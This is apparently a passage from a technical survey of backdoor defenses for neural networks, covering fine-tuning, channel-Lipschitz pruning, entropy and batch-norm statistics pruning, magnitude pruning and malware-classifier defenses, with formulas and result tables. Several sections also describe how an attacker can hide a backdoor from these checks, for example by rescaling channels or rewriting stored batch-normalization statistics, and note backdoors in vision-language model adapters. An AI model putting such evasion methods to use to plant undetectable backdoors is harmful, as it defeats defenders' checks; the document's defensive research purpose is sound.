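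Whether fine-tuning works also depends on the poisoning rate, the share of training data the attacker altered. *Towards Stable Backdoor Purification through Feature Shift Tuning* (Min, Qin and colleagues, 2023) found that it worked at rates of at least 10% but usually failed at 5% or less. Across four attacks at rates of 1% and 0.5%, fine-tuning lowered the average ASR only from 90% to 74%. The network's internal representations of triggered images formed a separate cluster at a 10% rate, but at 1% they were mixed with those of clean images from the target class.

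Liu and colleagues expected overlap to help fine-tuning, but Min and colleagues found that it hurts. These are different kinds of overlap, because clean and triggered images can activate the same neurons in patterns that are still easy to tell apart. Still, Min and colleagues' finding weakens the assumption that fine-tuning will remove a backdoor that shares neurons with the normal task. *Gradient Norm-based Fine-Tuning*, a 2025 study of speech recognition, also reports that plain fine-tuning kept clean accuracy high without reducing the attack success rate.

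Lin, Liu and colleagues (2024) report in *Unveiling and Mitigating Backdoor Vulnerabilities based on Unlearning Weight Changes* that plain fine-tuning can bring a backdoor back after a defender has pruned neurons. To prevent this, they add a term to the fine-tuning loss that penalizes large gradients.

In tests by Xu, Xu and Zhu (2026, *TARE*), backdoor removal depended heavily on the attack and on how the backdoored network was trained. They counted a backdoor as removed if the ASR ended at 5% or less. Fine-tuning, fine-pruning and a guided form of fine-tuning removed BadNets in all 33 runs, but succeeded in only one of 69 runs against Blended and three other attacks. The strict threshold explains some of these failures, since the 8.3% ASR that Zhu and colleagues reached on Blended would also count as a failure. But when Xu and colleagues changed only the learning-rate schedule used to train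 the backdoored network, the three methods removed BadNets in just 15 of 33 runs.

### What an attacker could still do

Liu and colleagues tested only convolutional networks with ReLU, and say their results may not carry over to other designs, such as the recurrent networks then common in language processing. They also offer no guarantee for the networks they did test, because fine-tuning starts from weights that the attacker chose. If the attacker can find a starting point close to a solution that works well on clean data but keeps the backdoor, fine-tuning may settle on that solution.

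Their game omits this attacker because it includes only two attacks, and neither is designed for a defense that combines pruning and fine-tuning. Such omissions are common. *SoK* (Abad, Krček and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defenses and found that researchers almost never test a defense against an attacker who knows about it. Fine-pruning was the third most common method those papers used for comparison.

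Liu and colleagues suggest adding random noise to the weights before fine-tuning. Enough noise would erase the backdoor, since the extreme case is equivalent to training from scratch, but they don't establish how much a defender needs. Min and colleagues later tried something similar on just the final classification layer, replacing its weights with random ones, freezing it, and retraining the rest of the network. At low poisoning rates, this left an average ASR of 15%, compared with 74% after ordinary fine-tuning, and clean accuracy fell from 94.7% to 91.8%. When they retrained the new final layer too instead of freezing it, the ASR was still 53%.

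A low ASR after repair may not mean that the backdoor is completely gone. *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense* (2024) reports that backdoors returned within a few epochs when repaired networks were retrained on a very small number of triggered examples, while a network that had never had a backdoor kept a low ASR under the same retraining. The difference suggests that the repairs left part of the backdoor in the weights, though an attacker would need some way to retrain the network to exploit it.

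## Choosing channels from the weights alone

Fine-pruning needs clean images to find the inactive neurons and to retrain the network afterwards. A defender who has only the weights can use Channel Lipschitzness based Pruning (CLP), which Zheng and colleagues introduced in 2022. CLP calculates a score for each channel from its weights and prunes the channels whose scores are unusually high for their layer, with no retraining. *Fusing Pruned and Backdoored Models* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes CLP as the first backdoor defense that needs no data.

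Zheng and colleagues' method starts from the observation that a trigger is usually a small change to the image but completely changes the network's answer. They reason that the channels that detect the trigger must be very sensitive to small changes in the input.

### The Lipschitz constant of a channel

The Lipschitz constant of a function is the largest rate at which its output can change as its input changes. Formally, it is the smallest number $L$ for which

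$$\|g(x) - g(x')\|_2 \le L\,\|x - x'\|_2 \quad \text{for all } x, x'$$

The function $g(x) = 3x$ has a Lipschitz constant of 3. ReLU has a constant of 1, because it never moves two numbers further apart.

For a linear layer $f(x) = Wx + b$, the bias cancels when one output is subtracted from the other. The constant is then the largest factor by which the matrix $W$ can stretch a vector. This factor is the spectral norm of $W$, or its largest singular value:

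$$\sigma(W) = \max_{z \neq 0} \frac{\|Wz\|_2}{\|z\|_2}$$

The channel Lipschitz constant applies the same idea to everything between the input image and the output of one channel. For channel $k$ in layer $l$ and an image $x$, that function is

$$F_k^{(l)}(x) = w_k^{(l)} h^{(l-1)} + b_k^{(l)}, \qquad h^{(i)} = \phi\left(W^{(i)} h^{(i-1)} + b^{(i)}\right), \qquad h^{(0)} = x$$

Here $h^{(i)}$ is the output of layer $i$, $\phi$ is ReLU, and $w_k^{(l)}$ is the channel's own row of the weight matrix $W^{(l)}$. The exact constant is hard to calculate for a deep network, so Zheng and colleagues use an upper bound. Suppose two images differ by a distance $d$. After the first layer their representations differ by at most $\sigma(W^{(1)})\,d$, and ReLU cannot increase the difference. The second layer multiplies it by at most $\sigma(W^{(2)})$, and so on up to layer $l-1$. Channel $k$ then applies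 only its own row $w_k^{(l)}$, which can stretch the difference by at most the length of that row. Multiplying these factors gives

$$\|F_k^{(l)}\|_{\text{Lip}} \le \|w_k^{(l)}\|_2 \prod_{i=1}^{l-1} \sigma(W^{(i)})$$

The product on the right, $c$, is the same for every channel in layer $l$, because they all receive their input from the same earlier layers. It multiplies every score in the layer, along with the layer's mean and standard deviation, so leaving it out doesn't change which channels stand out. The defender can therefore compare only the channels' own weights. ResNet-18 has skip connections, which add a block's input to its output. These change the value of $c$, but the channels in a layer still share it.

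After this cancellation, the score measures only the size of a channel's own weights, so it can rank channels differently from their true Lipschitz constants. For example, a first layer might have two neurons that output $\text{ReLU}(3x_1)$ and $\text{ReLU}(x_2)$, followed by a second layer in which channel A is twice the second neuron and channel B is 1.5 times the first. A has the higher score, 2 against 1.5, but its output can change at a rate of at most 2, while B's can change at a rate of up to 4.5. The bound assumes that each channel depends on the most sensitive direction of the layer before it, but A depends only on the less sensitive neuron.

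*BAN* (2024) makes the related criticism that CLP relies on an upper bound on each channel's Lipschitz constant without thoroughly discussing how these constants relate to that of the whole network.

### Batch normalization and convolution

In most of the networks that researchers test, batch normalization follows each convolution. Once training is over, it uses a stored mean $r_k$ and a stored variance $v_k$ for each channel, so it is a linear operation too:

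$$\gamma_k \frac{w_k^{\top} h + b_k - r_k}{\sqrt{v_k + \epsilon}} + \beta_k = \frac{\gamma_k}{\sqrt{v_k + \epsilon}}\, w_k^{\top} h + \text{constant}$$

Here $\gamma_k$ and $\beta_k$ are the learned scale and shift, and $\epsilon$ is a small number that prevents division by zero. Zheng and colleagues treat the convolution and the normalization as one linear layer, so they multiply the channel's weights by $\gamma_k / \sqrt{v_k + \epsilon}$ before scoring them.

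This step can reverse the ranking of two channels. When $\gamma_k$ is 1, a channel with a weight norm of 0.5 and a stored standard deviation of 0.1 scores 5, while a channel with a norm of 2 and a standard deviation of 2 scores 1. The raw norm would be a poor measure because, during training, normalization cancels any change in the overall size of a channel's weights.

The stored variance also preserves some information about the training data. A channel that stayed nearly constant during training has a small variance, which raises its score. This may help CLP find channels that rarely respond to anything except the trigger, even though the defender has no images.

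To score a channel in a convolutional layer, Zheng and colleagues rearrange its filter into a small matrix with one row per input channel and one column per position in the filter. A 3 × 3 filter with 64 input channels becomes a 64 × 9 matrix, and the largest singular value of that matrix is the channel's score. The survey *Countering Backdoor Attacks in Image Recognition* (2024) describes the score in the same way. One could calculate the exact spectral norm by writing the whole convolution as a matrix, but that matrix would be very large because it repeats the filter's weights for every position in the image.

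The shortcut ignores the overlap between neighboring positions of the filter. For example, suppose two 3 × 3 filters each read a single channel, one with a weight of 1 everywhere and the other with a weight of 3 in the center and 0 elsewhere. Both have a norm of 3 when rearranged, but on an evenly colored image the first multiplies the input by 9, while the second always multiplies its input by 3. In general, the exact norm of a 3 × 3 filter is between one and three times the shortcut's value. CLP's score is therefore not strictly an upper bound, and two channels with equal scores can differ threefold in how strongly they can respond.

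### The pruning rule

Let $q_k$ be the score of channel $k$, and let $\mu^{(l)}$ and $s^{(l)}$ be the mean and standard deviation of the scores in layer $l$. CLP prunes the channel if

$$q_k > \mu^{(l)} + u\, s^{(l)}$$

The defender has to choose only $u$. Zheng and colleagues set it to 3 on CIFAR-10 and to 5 on Tiny ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes. They note that this kind of threshold is commonly used to identify outliers in a normal distribution. The rule can also prune channels from a network with no backdoor. If that network's scores followed a normal distribution exactly, about 0.13% of them would exceed the threshold at $u = 3$, or around six of the 4,800 convolutional channels in ResNet-18.

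Whether the rule catches a group of outliers depends on how many there are. Suppose a layer has 64 channels, the ordinary ones all score 1.0 and the backdoor channels all score 2.0. These numbers are invented, and the rest is arithmetic:

| Backdoor channels | Mean score | Standard deviation | Threshold at $u = 3$ | Backdoor channels pruned? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.016 | 0.124 | 1.388 | Yes |
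| 4 | 1.063 | 0.242 | 1.789 | Yes |
| 8 | 1.125 | 0.331 | 2.117 | No |

The outliers raise both the mean and the standard deviation, and with eight of them the threshold rises above their own score, so they are not pruned. The same would happen if the eight channels scored 200 instead of 2, because the threshold would rise with their scores.

The same arithmetic gives a limit for any layer, whatever its scores. Write each score as a number of standard deviations from the layer's mean, so that these numbers have a mean of 0 and a mean square of 1. Suppose the rule prunes a fraction $p$ of the channels, and their average is $m$, which must be greater than $u$. The remaining channels must then average $-pm/(1-p)$ to bring the overall mean to 0. The mean square of a group is never less than the square of its mean, so

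$$1 \ge p\,m^2 + (1-p)\left(\frac{pm}{1-p}\right)^2 = \frac{p\,m^2}{1-p} > \frac{p\,u^2}{1-p}$$

Rearranging gives

$$p < \frac{1}{1+u^2}$$

Cantelli's inequality implies that CLP always prunes less than 10% of a layer at $u = 3$, and less than 3.8% at $u = 5$. In a layer of 64 channels, the limit is six channels at $u = 3$ and two at $u = 5$. Liu and colleagues (2018) had to remove more than two-thirds of a layer before their backdoors failed, so they could tolerate many wrong choices, but CLP has to find the right channels among the few it can prune.

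One extreme channel can also raise the threshold above the scores of other outliers. Suppose that 60 of the 64 channels score 1, three score 2 and one scores 10. The threshold at $u = 3$ is then about 4.6, so the rule prunes only the channel that scores 10. If the defender excluded that channel and applied the rule again, the threshold would fall to about 1.7 and the rule would also prune the three channels that score 2. Repeating the rule would not help with eight equal outliers, because the first pass prunes nothing.

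### Whether the score finds the backdoor channels

Zheng and colleagues compared the score with trigger-activated change (TAC), which measures how much the trigger alters a channel's output. They plotted the two quantities for each layer of a ResNet-18 with a BadNets backdoor. The two were strongly correlated, and most channels with extremely high TAC also had abnormally high scores.

This is direct evidence that the score can work, but it comes from one attack on one kind of network. Mathematically, the two measures need not agree in general, because the bound is for the worst possible change to the input, while TAC is for one particular trigger. A channel may have large weights because it detects something the normal task needs, and a trigger may work through modest changes in many channels.

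Varying $u$ gives indirect evidence about more attacks. As Zheng and colleagues lowered $u$ and pruned more channels, the attack success rate (ASR) fell almost to zero before clean accuracy began to drop. The gap between these two points was wide for Blended, where any $u$ from 3 to 5 worked about equally well. It was narrowest for the clean-label attack, and Zheng and colleagues suggest that this attack's channels have less unusual scores.

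When $u$ came close to zero, the ASR of some attacks rose again to 100%. Zheng and colleagues explain that the network's answers no longer make sense by then because so many channels are gone. At $u = 0$ the rule prunes only the channels that score above their layer's mean, which is about half of them if the scores are spread symmetrically, not nearly all of them as Zheng and colleagues say. Losing these channels in every layer is apparently enough to wreck the network. If the damaged network gives every image the target label, its ASR is 100% whether or not the trigger still has any effect.

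Iwahana and colleagues compared existing methods against TAC. Reconstructive neuron pruning, which needs clean data, matched TAC more consistently than CLP and the other methods did, but it did poorly on Tiny ImageNet.

### Results in 2022

Zheng and colleagues tested CLP on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18 networks against seven backdoor attacks: BadNets with one target label, BadNets with a different target for each class, Trojan, the clean-label attack, Blended, the input-aware attack and WaNet. CLP reduced the average ASR from 98.72% to 2.81%, while clean accuracy fell from 94.03% to 93.36%. The input-aware attack had the highest ASR after pruning, at 9.88%.

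The rival defenses each had 500 clean images to work with. Fine-tuning left an average attack success rate of 36%, and fine-pruning left 39%. Adversarial neuron pruning, which looks for neurons that are sensitive to small changes in their weights, left 18%. The closest rival was neural attention distillation, a guided form of fine-tuning, at 4.3%.

On Tiny ImageNet, CLP reduced the average ASR from 97.47% to 1.89% and lowered accuracy by 1.04 points. Adversarial neuron pruning had the next-lowest average ASR, 17.6%, although it used 1,000 clean images.

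CLP is also fast because it never runs the network. It took 2.87 seconds on a CPU, compared with 12.35 seconds for fine-tuning on a GPU. Zheng and colleagues call this almost five times faster, but the ratio is 4.3.

Some of the figures published by Zheng and colleagues contradict one another. They say that they poisoned 10% of the training data by default. Yet for the five attacks they also tested at other poisoning rates, every clean accuracy in the main CIFAR-10 table matches the rows labeled 1% in the table of poisoning rates. They probably swapped the labels 1% and 10% in that second table. They write that CLP left the clean-label attack with an ASR of about 10% at a poisoning rate of 1%, but the table has this figure in a row labeled 10%. As one would expect from less poisoning, the networks in the rows labeled 10% also have higher clean accuracy, and the Blended attack succeeds less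 often in them before pruning (84% versus 100%).

If the labels are swapped, the main results use 10% poisoning, and CLP also worked well at 1%. At that rate, the attack success rate after pruning was 10.0% for the clean-label attack and 3.3% or less for the other four.

The CIFAR-10 table also almost certainly contains a copying mistake in its results for rival methods. It lists the same accuracy and ASR, to two decimal places, for neural attention distillation as for adversarial neuron pruning on each of BadNets with one target, the input-aware attack and WaNet. The ASRs listed for neural attention distillation average 3.67%, but the table prints 4.30%, so at least some of the wrong figures are probably in that column. CLP's averages match its individual results.

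### Choosing $u$ without data

The best value of $u$ depends on the network's design. Zheng and colleagues tested BadNets on several sizes of three convolutional designs, ResNet, VGG and SENet. The best value for VGG-16 was about 9, which did not work for the other networks. VGG and SENet tolerated a wider range of values than ResNet. They recommend a value between 3 and 4 in general.

The limit on pruning is much lower for VGG-16 than for the other networks. At $u = 9$, the rule can prune at most 1.2% of a layer, which is six channels out of 512 and none from a layer of 64. A threshold this high works only if the backdoor depends on a few channels with scores far above the rest.

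CLP calculates its scores without data, but choosing a threshold with any confidence still requires some data. A defender with some clean images could try several values of $u$ and watch the accuracy, but one who has only the weights has to rely on a value that worked for another network.

### Later tests

Iwahana and colleagues retested CLP in 2025, also on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18 and $u = 3$. Their results were much worse. For the five attacks that both groups tested, clean accuracy and ASR after pruning were:

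| Attack | 2022 test | 2025 test |
|---|---|---|
| BadNets, one target | 93.5% / 1.4% | 91.3% / 33.1% |
| Trojan | 93.5% / 2.1% | 84.0% / 1.2% |
| Blended | 94.1% / 1.9% | 90.1% / 30.5% |
| Input-aware | 92.8% / 9.9% | 90.2% / 7.4% |
| WaNet | 94.1% / 0.6% | 10.2% / 100% |

With a sixth attack included, average accuracy fell from 93.7% to 75.7% and the average ASR was still 29.3%. The WaNet result accounts for much of this. With ten equally common classes, a network gets 10% accuracy and a 100% ASR by giving the target label to almost every image. Pruning had destroyed the classifier, so the 100% ASR does not show that the backdoor survived. Without WaNet, accuracy after pruning averages 88.8% and the ASR 15.2%, which is still far from the results of 2022.

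Iwahana and colleagues used a picture of a sunflower as the BadNets trigger instead of Zheng and colleagues' patch of 3 × 3 pixels, trained the networks for 100 epochs instead of 150, and took their version of CLP from BackdoorBench, a public collection of attacks and defenses. They did not investigate which difference mattered. A defender would not know the attacker's trigger or number of training epochs, so a method that depends on them is hard to trust.

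The same threshold did no better on other datasets or in a deeper network. On GTSRB, a set of German traffic signs in 43 classes, the average ASR after pruning was 52%, and the Blended attack still succeeded 99% of the time. On Tiny ImageNet, the average ASR fell to 1.8%, but accuracy dropped from 62.2% to 52.6%. Iwahana and colleagues kept $u = 3$ there rather than raising it to 5, which probably made the loss of accuracy worse. In ResNet-50, CLP lowered the average ASR on CIFAR-10 to 9.8%, but accuracy fell from 92.2% to 50.4%, which seriously weakens the advice to set $u$ between 3 and 4 for any architecture.

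CLP has also done badly outside convolutional networks. *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* adapts it to two models that answer questions about images and caption them. The backdoors are in the adapter, a small component that converts image features into a form the language model can use. The adapter is two fully connected layers in LLaVA-1.5 and a module that merges image features in Qwen3-VL. Zheng and colleagues derived the score for a stack of convolutions and batch normalization, and neither adapter has that structure.

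In LLaVA-1.5, CLP's effect depended on both the attack and the task. After CLP, BadNets had an ASR of 60% in captioning but 4% in question answering. ISSBA, an attack that hides a different trigger in each image, had an ASR of 3% in captioning and 92% in question answering. In Qwen3-VL, the ASR stayed above 93% for all six attacks on both tasks.

The experiments do not isolate the effect of batch normalization, but an analysis of the LLaVA-1.5 adapter suggests another reason for the failures. *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* compares the weight changes from backdoored fine-tuning with those from honest fine-tuning. The backdoor had pointed a few of the changes in different directions without making them larger, as the singular values were almost identical in both cases. A score based on the size of a channel's weights is therefore poorly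 suited to finding this kind of backdoor. CLP and the other older defenses left at least 93% of the strength of the weight changes along those directions.

### Hiding a backdoor from the score

An attacker who supplies the trained network can also change the scores without changing the network's output for any image. Because $\text{ReLU}(10h) = 10\,\text{ReLU}(h)$, the attacker can multiply a channel's batch-normalization scale and shift by 10, then divide the next layer's weights for that channel by 10. This makes the channel's score ten times as high. It works wherever a channel feeds only the next layer, as in the first convolution of each ResNet-18 block.

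Suppose the attacker rescales eight ordinary channels this way in the 64-channel layer from the example, which also has four backdoor channels. The other ordinary channels still score 1, the backdoor channels 2 and the rescaled ones 10. The threshold at $u = 3$ rises from 1.8 to about 11.1, so CLP prunes nothing and the backdoor stays. This result is calculated, and Zheng and colleagues did not test such an attack. Attackers have since begun to consider what a backdoor looks like in the weights. *Towards Backdoor Stealthiness in Model Parameter Space* (2025) tests a new attack against 17 defenses, including CLP.

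## Choosing neurons by their activation statistics

The size of a channel's weights limits how strongly it can react to a trigger, but its outputs on real inputs are more direct evidence. In 2022, Zheng, Tang and colleagues, who developed CLP, published two more scores based on these outputs in *Pre-activation Distributions Expose Backdoor Neurons*. The scores are designed to find neurons whose values on triggered inputs differ clearly from their values on clean ones. These neurons don't have to be dormant on clean inputs, so the scores could also find neurons that serve both the backdoor and the normal task.

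### Entropy-based pruning

A neuron's pre-activation is its value before the nonlinear function. For a convolutional channel, Zheng and colleagues take the largest value in the channel's map. They use pre-activations because ReLU would distort the distribution.

Over many clean images, a neuron's pre-activations roughly follow a normal distribution. If a fraction $\rho$ of the images carry the trigger, the values follow a mixture of two:

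$$\phi_k \sim (1-\rho)\,N(\mu_k, \sigma_k^2) + \rho\,N(\hat\mu_k, \hat\sigma_k^2)$$

In an ordinary neuron the two parts nearly coincide, but in a backdoor neuron their means are far apart. Entropy-based pruning (EP) detects this separation without knowing which images carry the trigger. The defender rescales each neuron's values to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, then calculates their differential entropy:

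$$h_k = -\int p_k(z) \log p_k(z)\, dz$$

where $p_k$ is the density of the rescaled values. Among all distributions with a variance of 1, the normal distribution has the highest entropy, about 1.42 with natural logarithms. Two separate clusters have less.

Suppose a neuron's activations have a mean of 0 on clean images and 6 on triggered images, with a variance of 1 on each. If 10% of the images are triggered, the neuron's entropy after rescaling is about 1.02. If only 1% are triggered, the entropy is about 1.32, much closer to that of an ordinary neuron.

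EP prunes neuron $k$ if $h_k$ is more than $u$ standard deviations below its layer's mean. Zheng and colleagues set $u$ to 3 on CIFAR-10 and 4 on Tiny ImageNet. CLP uses the same kind of threshold, so its limit on how much of a layer can be pruned also applies to EP.

To use EP, the defender needs the network and poisoned data, but not the trigger or a list of the poisoned images. *BackdoorBench* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) lists the same two inputs for EP in its catalog of 32 defenses. EP therefore suits someone who trained a network on untrusted data and still has that data. It is less suitable for someone who downloaded a finished network, because they usually have no triggered images to run through it.

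Features other than triggers can produce two clusters. A neuron that responds only to trucks would have 10% of its CIFAR-10 values in a separate cluster, because trucks are one of ten equally common classes. If the clusters were as far apart as in the example, its entropy would also be 1.02. In the layers that Zheng and colleagues plotted, the low-entropy neurons included those most important to the backdoor and some less important ones.

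### Comparing stored and measured statistics

Batch-normalization-statistics pruning (BNP) requires the network and a small set of clean images, which can be unlabeled. It uses the means and variances that batch normalization stores, so it works only on networks with batch normalization. If some training images carried a trigger, the stored values reflect a mixture of clean and triggered inputs. The defender measures the mean $\mu_k$ and variance $\sigma_k^2$ on the clean images and compares them with the stored values $\tilde\mu_k$ and $\tilde\sigma_k^2$.

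The score is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much one distribution differs from another. For two normal distributions it is

$$D_k = \log\frac{\tilde\sigma_k}{\sigma_k} + \frac{\sigma_k^2 + (\mu_k - \tilde\mu_k)^2}{2\tilde\sigma_k^2} - \frac{1}{2}$$

Consider a normal neuron with a stored mean of 0 and a stored variance of 1. On clean images, the defender measures a mean of 0.02 and a variance of 0.98:

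$$D = 0.0101 + \frac{0.98 + 0.0004}{2} - 0.5 \approx 0.0003$$

For a suspicious neuron, take the one from the entropy example. Its clean values have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, but training on 10% triggered images gives it a stored mean of 0.6 and a stored variance of 4.24:

$$D = 0.722 + \frac{1 + 0.36}{8.48} - 0.5 \approx 0.383$$

The suspicious neuron scores more than a thousand times as high. BNP prunes neurons that score more than $u$ standard deviations above their layer's mean, with the same values of $u$ as EP. A neuron that responds only to trucks does not get a high score, because trucks are about as common in the clean images as in the training set.

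Like EP, BNP has a weaker signal to detect at low poisoning rates. When 1% of the images contain the trigger, the suspicious neuron's score falls to about 0.022. Zheng and colleagues found the same weakness in some of their tests. When they lowered the poisoning rate from 10% to 5%, the attack success rate (ASR) of the clean-label attack after pruning rose from 0.9% to 15.9% with EP and from 7.0% to 12.1% with BNP.

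Small triggers also weaken the score. Batch normalization averages over every position in a channel's map, so a trigger that affects one position in 16 moves the stored mean only one-sixteenth as far as it would if it affected every position equally.

BNP needs very few clean images. On CIFAR-10, ten were enough to remove BadNets, Blended and the clean-label attack. One likely reason is that each image supplies many values per channel, one for every position. The clean images must resemble the training data, since any other difference between the two would also change the measured statistics. When Zheng and colleagues replaced 10% of the images with distorted ones, accuracy after BNP fell by up to 2.6 points, but the ASR stayed below 2%.

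### Results against adversarial neuron pruning

Zheng and colleagues compared both methods with Wu and Wang's adversarial neuron pruning (ANP), using ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with 10% poisoning. Refool, one of the attacks in the comparison, uses a natural-looking reflection as its trigger. Each cell gives clean accuracy, then ASR.

| Attack | No defense | ANP | EP | BNP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets, one target | 93.9% / 100% | 93.5% / 3.5% | 93.9% / 0.9% | 93.6% / 1.6% |
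| BadNets, all-to-all | 94.6% / 93.9% | 90.3% / 86.2% | 94.5% / 0.6% | 94.3% / 0.7% |
| Clean-label | 95.0% / 98.8% | 91.1% / 11.8% | 94.4% / 0.9% | 94.1% / 7.0% |
| WaNet | 94.1% / 99.7% | 94.1% / 0.5% | 93.8% / 2.8% | 94.1% / 3.4% |
| Blended | 94.2% / 99.6% | 93.7% / 5.0% | 93.7% / 2.2% | 94.2% / 2.7% |
| Refool | 94.2% / 98.4% | 91.7% / 27.0% | 93.4% / 8.9% | 93.7% / 6.5% |
| Input-aware | 93.9% / 97.9% | 93.5% / 10.6% | 93.2% / 0.9% | 93.2% / 0.6% |

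The average ASR was 20.7% after ANP, 2.5% after EP and 3.2% after BNP. BNP is the fairer comparison with ANP, because both used 500 clean images while EP used poisoned data. Much of the gap between ANP and BNP comes from the all-to-all attack. Without it, the averages are 9.7% for ANP and 3.6% for BNP. Zheng and colleagues' table shows an ASR below 1% for only four of seven attacks with EP and two with BNP, although they write that both of their methods reduced it below 1%.

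They also counted how many neurons each method had to prune to bring the ASR below 10%. Accuracy at that point is in parentheses.

| Attack | ANP | EP | BNP |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets, one target | 4 (93.6%) | 2 (93.9%) | 3 (93.8%) |
| BadNets, all-to-all | 235 (80.0%) | 7 (94.7%) | 10 (94.6%) |
| Clean-label | 256 (91.5%) | 19 (94.9%) | 71 (94.1%) |
| WaNet | 3 (95.0%) | 43 (93.4%) | 13 (94.9%) |
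| Blended | 27 (93.8%) | 2 (94.2%) | 2 (94.2%) |
| Refool | 186 (63.9%) | 79 (93.2%) | 6 (94.0%) |
| Input-aware | 36 (93.3%) | 10 (93.7%) | 6 (93.7%) |

These counts show how well each score ranks the neurons. A defender cannot measure the ASR, so could not stop pruning at the same point. Still, EP disabled a BadNets backdoor by removing two of about 4,800 neurons, far fewer than inactivity-based pruning required in 2018.

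On Tiny ImageNet, the average ASR was 14.4% after ANP, 2.8% after EP and 3.8% after BNP. Refool still succeeded 17% of the time after EP and 24% after BNP, compared with 0.2% after ANP, although Zheng and colleagues say their methods totally removed the backdoors on this dataset. The ASRs for BadNets after EP and BNP match the CIFAR-10 figures to two decimal places, which may be a copying mistake.

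### Rewriting the stored statistics

An attacker who supplies the finished network can edit the values that BNP relies on. Zheng and colleagues describe this attack themselves. The attacker measures each channel's mean $\mu_k$ and standard deviation $\sigma_k$ on clean data, stores them in place of the original values, and adjusts the learned scale and shift to compensate:

$$\gamma_k = \frac{\sigma_k}{\tilde\sigma_k}\,\tilde\gamma_k, \qquad \beta_k = \tilde\beta_k + \tilde\gamma_k\,\frac{\mu_k - \tilde\mu_k}{\tilde\sigma_k}$$

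Here $\tilde\gamma_k$ and $\tilde\beta_k$ are the original scale and shift. (Zheng and colleagues print a different formula for $\beta_k$, which would change the network's output.)

Suppose the suspicious neuron above originally has a scale of 1 and a shift of 0. The attacker changes the stored mean from 0.6 to 0, the stored variance from 4.24 to 1, the scale to 0.486 and the shift to −0.291. A triggered value of 6 becomes 2.62 after normalization before and after the edit, so the backdoor still works. But the stored statistics now exactly match the clean ones, and the neuron's score falls from 0.383 to zero.

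Zheng and colleagues concede that BNP cannot detect neurons altered this way and propose no countermeasure. An attacker who can only poison the training data cannot make this edit. The edit does not change CLP's score, because it preserves the ratio of the scale to the stored standard deviation, but an attacker who can make it could combine it with the rescaling that hides channels from CLP.

EP and BNP do reduce the ASR of a different adaptive attack, in which the attacker penalizes the difference between clean and triggered pre-activations during training. Training collapsed when the penalty was strong. At the strongest penalty that still allowed training, pruning reduced the ASR of BadNets from 100% to 9.2% with EP and 0.3% with BNP.

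Two published attacks that make clean and triggered inputs look similar inside the network were harder to remove. Their ASRs were 36% and 37% after BNP, and 3% and 25% after EP. Zheng and colleagues say their methods still work with some degradation, but that is too favorable to BNP. *Towards Backdoor Stealthiness in Model Parameter Space* describes a later attack that spreads the backdoor so widely that even pruning by trigger-activated change (TAC) lowers clean accuracy.

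### Magnitude-based neuron pruning

BNP identifies neurons by a mismatch between their stored and measured statistics. In magnitude-based neuron pruning (MNP), the suspect filters are those whose weights are too large for their importance to the normal task. MNP comes from the same work in which Li and colleagues sorted filters into four kinds. They measure a filter's importance by how much the clean loss rises when they remove it.

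Weight decay, a common form of regularization, shrinks weights that the network doesn't need, so filters with larger weights tend to be more important. Backdoor filters are an exception because some of their weight is used for the trigger and contributes nothing on clean images.

To find such filters, Li and colleagues learn a mask $m_k$ between 0 and 1 for each filter by minimizing

$$L_{\text{clean}}(m) + \lambda \sum_k m_k \|w_k\|_2$$

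where $L_{\text{clean}}$ is the loss on clean images and $\|w_k\|_2$ is the size of the filter's weights. With their setting of $\lambda = 0.0005$, removing a filter of size 3 lowers the penalty by 0.0015, while removing one of size 1 lowers it by 0.0005. The larger filter therefore has to be three times as useful on clean images to keep its mask.

The full method has three steps:

1. Train a copy of the network to do worse on clean images while shrinking its weights. This exposes backdoor filters that were too small to stand out.
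2. Learn the masks above on that copy.
3. On the original network, learn masks between 1 and 2 that reward size instead of penalizing it. Filters that matter for clean images get higher values.

The defender adds the two masks for each filter and prunes the filters with the lowest totals. Li and colleagues pruned 30 filters from each network.

MNP was tested against ten attacks on ResNet-18 models trained on CIFAR-10, with 500 clean images for the defender. Some of the published averages do not match the individual results. By recalculated averages, MNP reduced ASR from 99.4% to 4.0% and accuracy from 92.9% to 92.2%. ANP left an average ASR of 14.3% and CLP 21.4%. The highest ASR after MNP was 20.4%, for DFST, an attack in which the attacker controls training. On a 12-class subset of ImageNet with ResNet-34, the average ASR after MNP was 4.5%.

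MNP also performs poorly at low poisoning rates. With 250 poisoned images out of 50,000, it reduced the ASR of one-target BadNets to 10.4%, but accuracy fell from 92.4% to 85.8%. It only reduced the ASR of all-to-all BadNets from 64% to 44%.

Li and colleagues say that size is less closely related to importance when the attacker trains the network without strong weight decay. An attacker could also disguise the sizes after training. Dividing a filter's weights and stored mean by 10, and its stored variance by 100, leaves the normalized output almost unchanged but reduces the filter's penalty to a tenth. Li and colleagues did not test this, so its effect on the full method is unknown.

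### Activation drift in malware classifiers

In *PBP*, Nguyen, Tran and colleagues (2024) apply the idea of shifted activations to networks that classify programs as benign or malicious. The attacker wants malware that carries the trigger to pass as benign. In a backdoored classifier, the trigger shifted the activations of the neurons most important to the backdoor, and the shift grew from layer to layer. The same trigger caused no substantial shift in a clean network.

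PBP uses this drift to choose neurons, but retrains them instead of pruning them. The defender trains a new network from scratch on a small clean dataset, both to minimize the usual loss and to match the means and variances of the backdoored network's activations in each layer. The defender marks the neurons with the largest gradients during this training as suspects. The defender then adds random noise to the backdoored network's weights and fine-tunes it on the clean data, reversing the updates to the suspect neurons every second step.

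Nguyen and colleagues tested PBP on EMBER, a dataset of Windows programs, and on Android apps from AndroZoo. The EMBER attack lets any malware with the trigger evade detection, while the AndroZoo attack does this for only one malware family. The defender had clean data equal to 10% of the training set. They tested poisoning rates from 0.5% to 5%.

| Dataset | Accuracy before | ASR before | Accuracy after PBP | ASR after PBP |
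|---|---|---|---|---|
| EMBER | 98.9–99.0% | 98.8–99.4% | 96.4–96.6% | 15.4–17.8% |
| AndroZoo | 98.5–98.6% | 82.9–99.9% | 96.6–96.9% | 0.9–13.3% |

Plain fine-tuning left the attack success rate (ASR) above 99% on EMBER and above 81% on AndroZoo. Nguyen and colleagues say that PBP reduces the ASR from 100% to almost 0%, but only its best AndroZoo results match that description.

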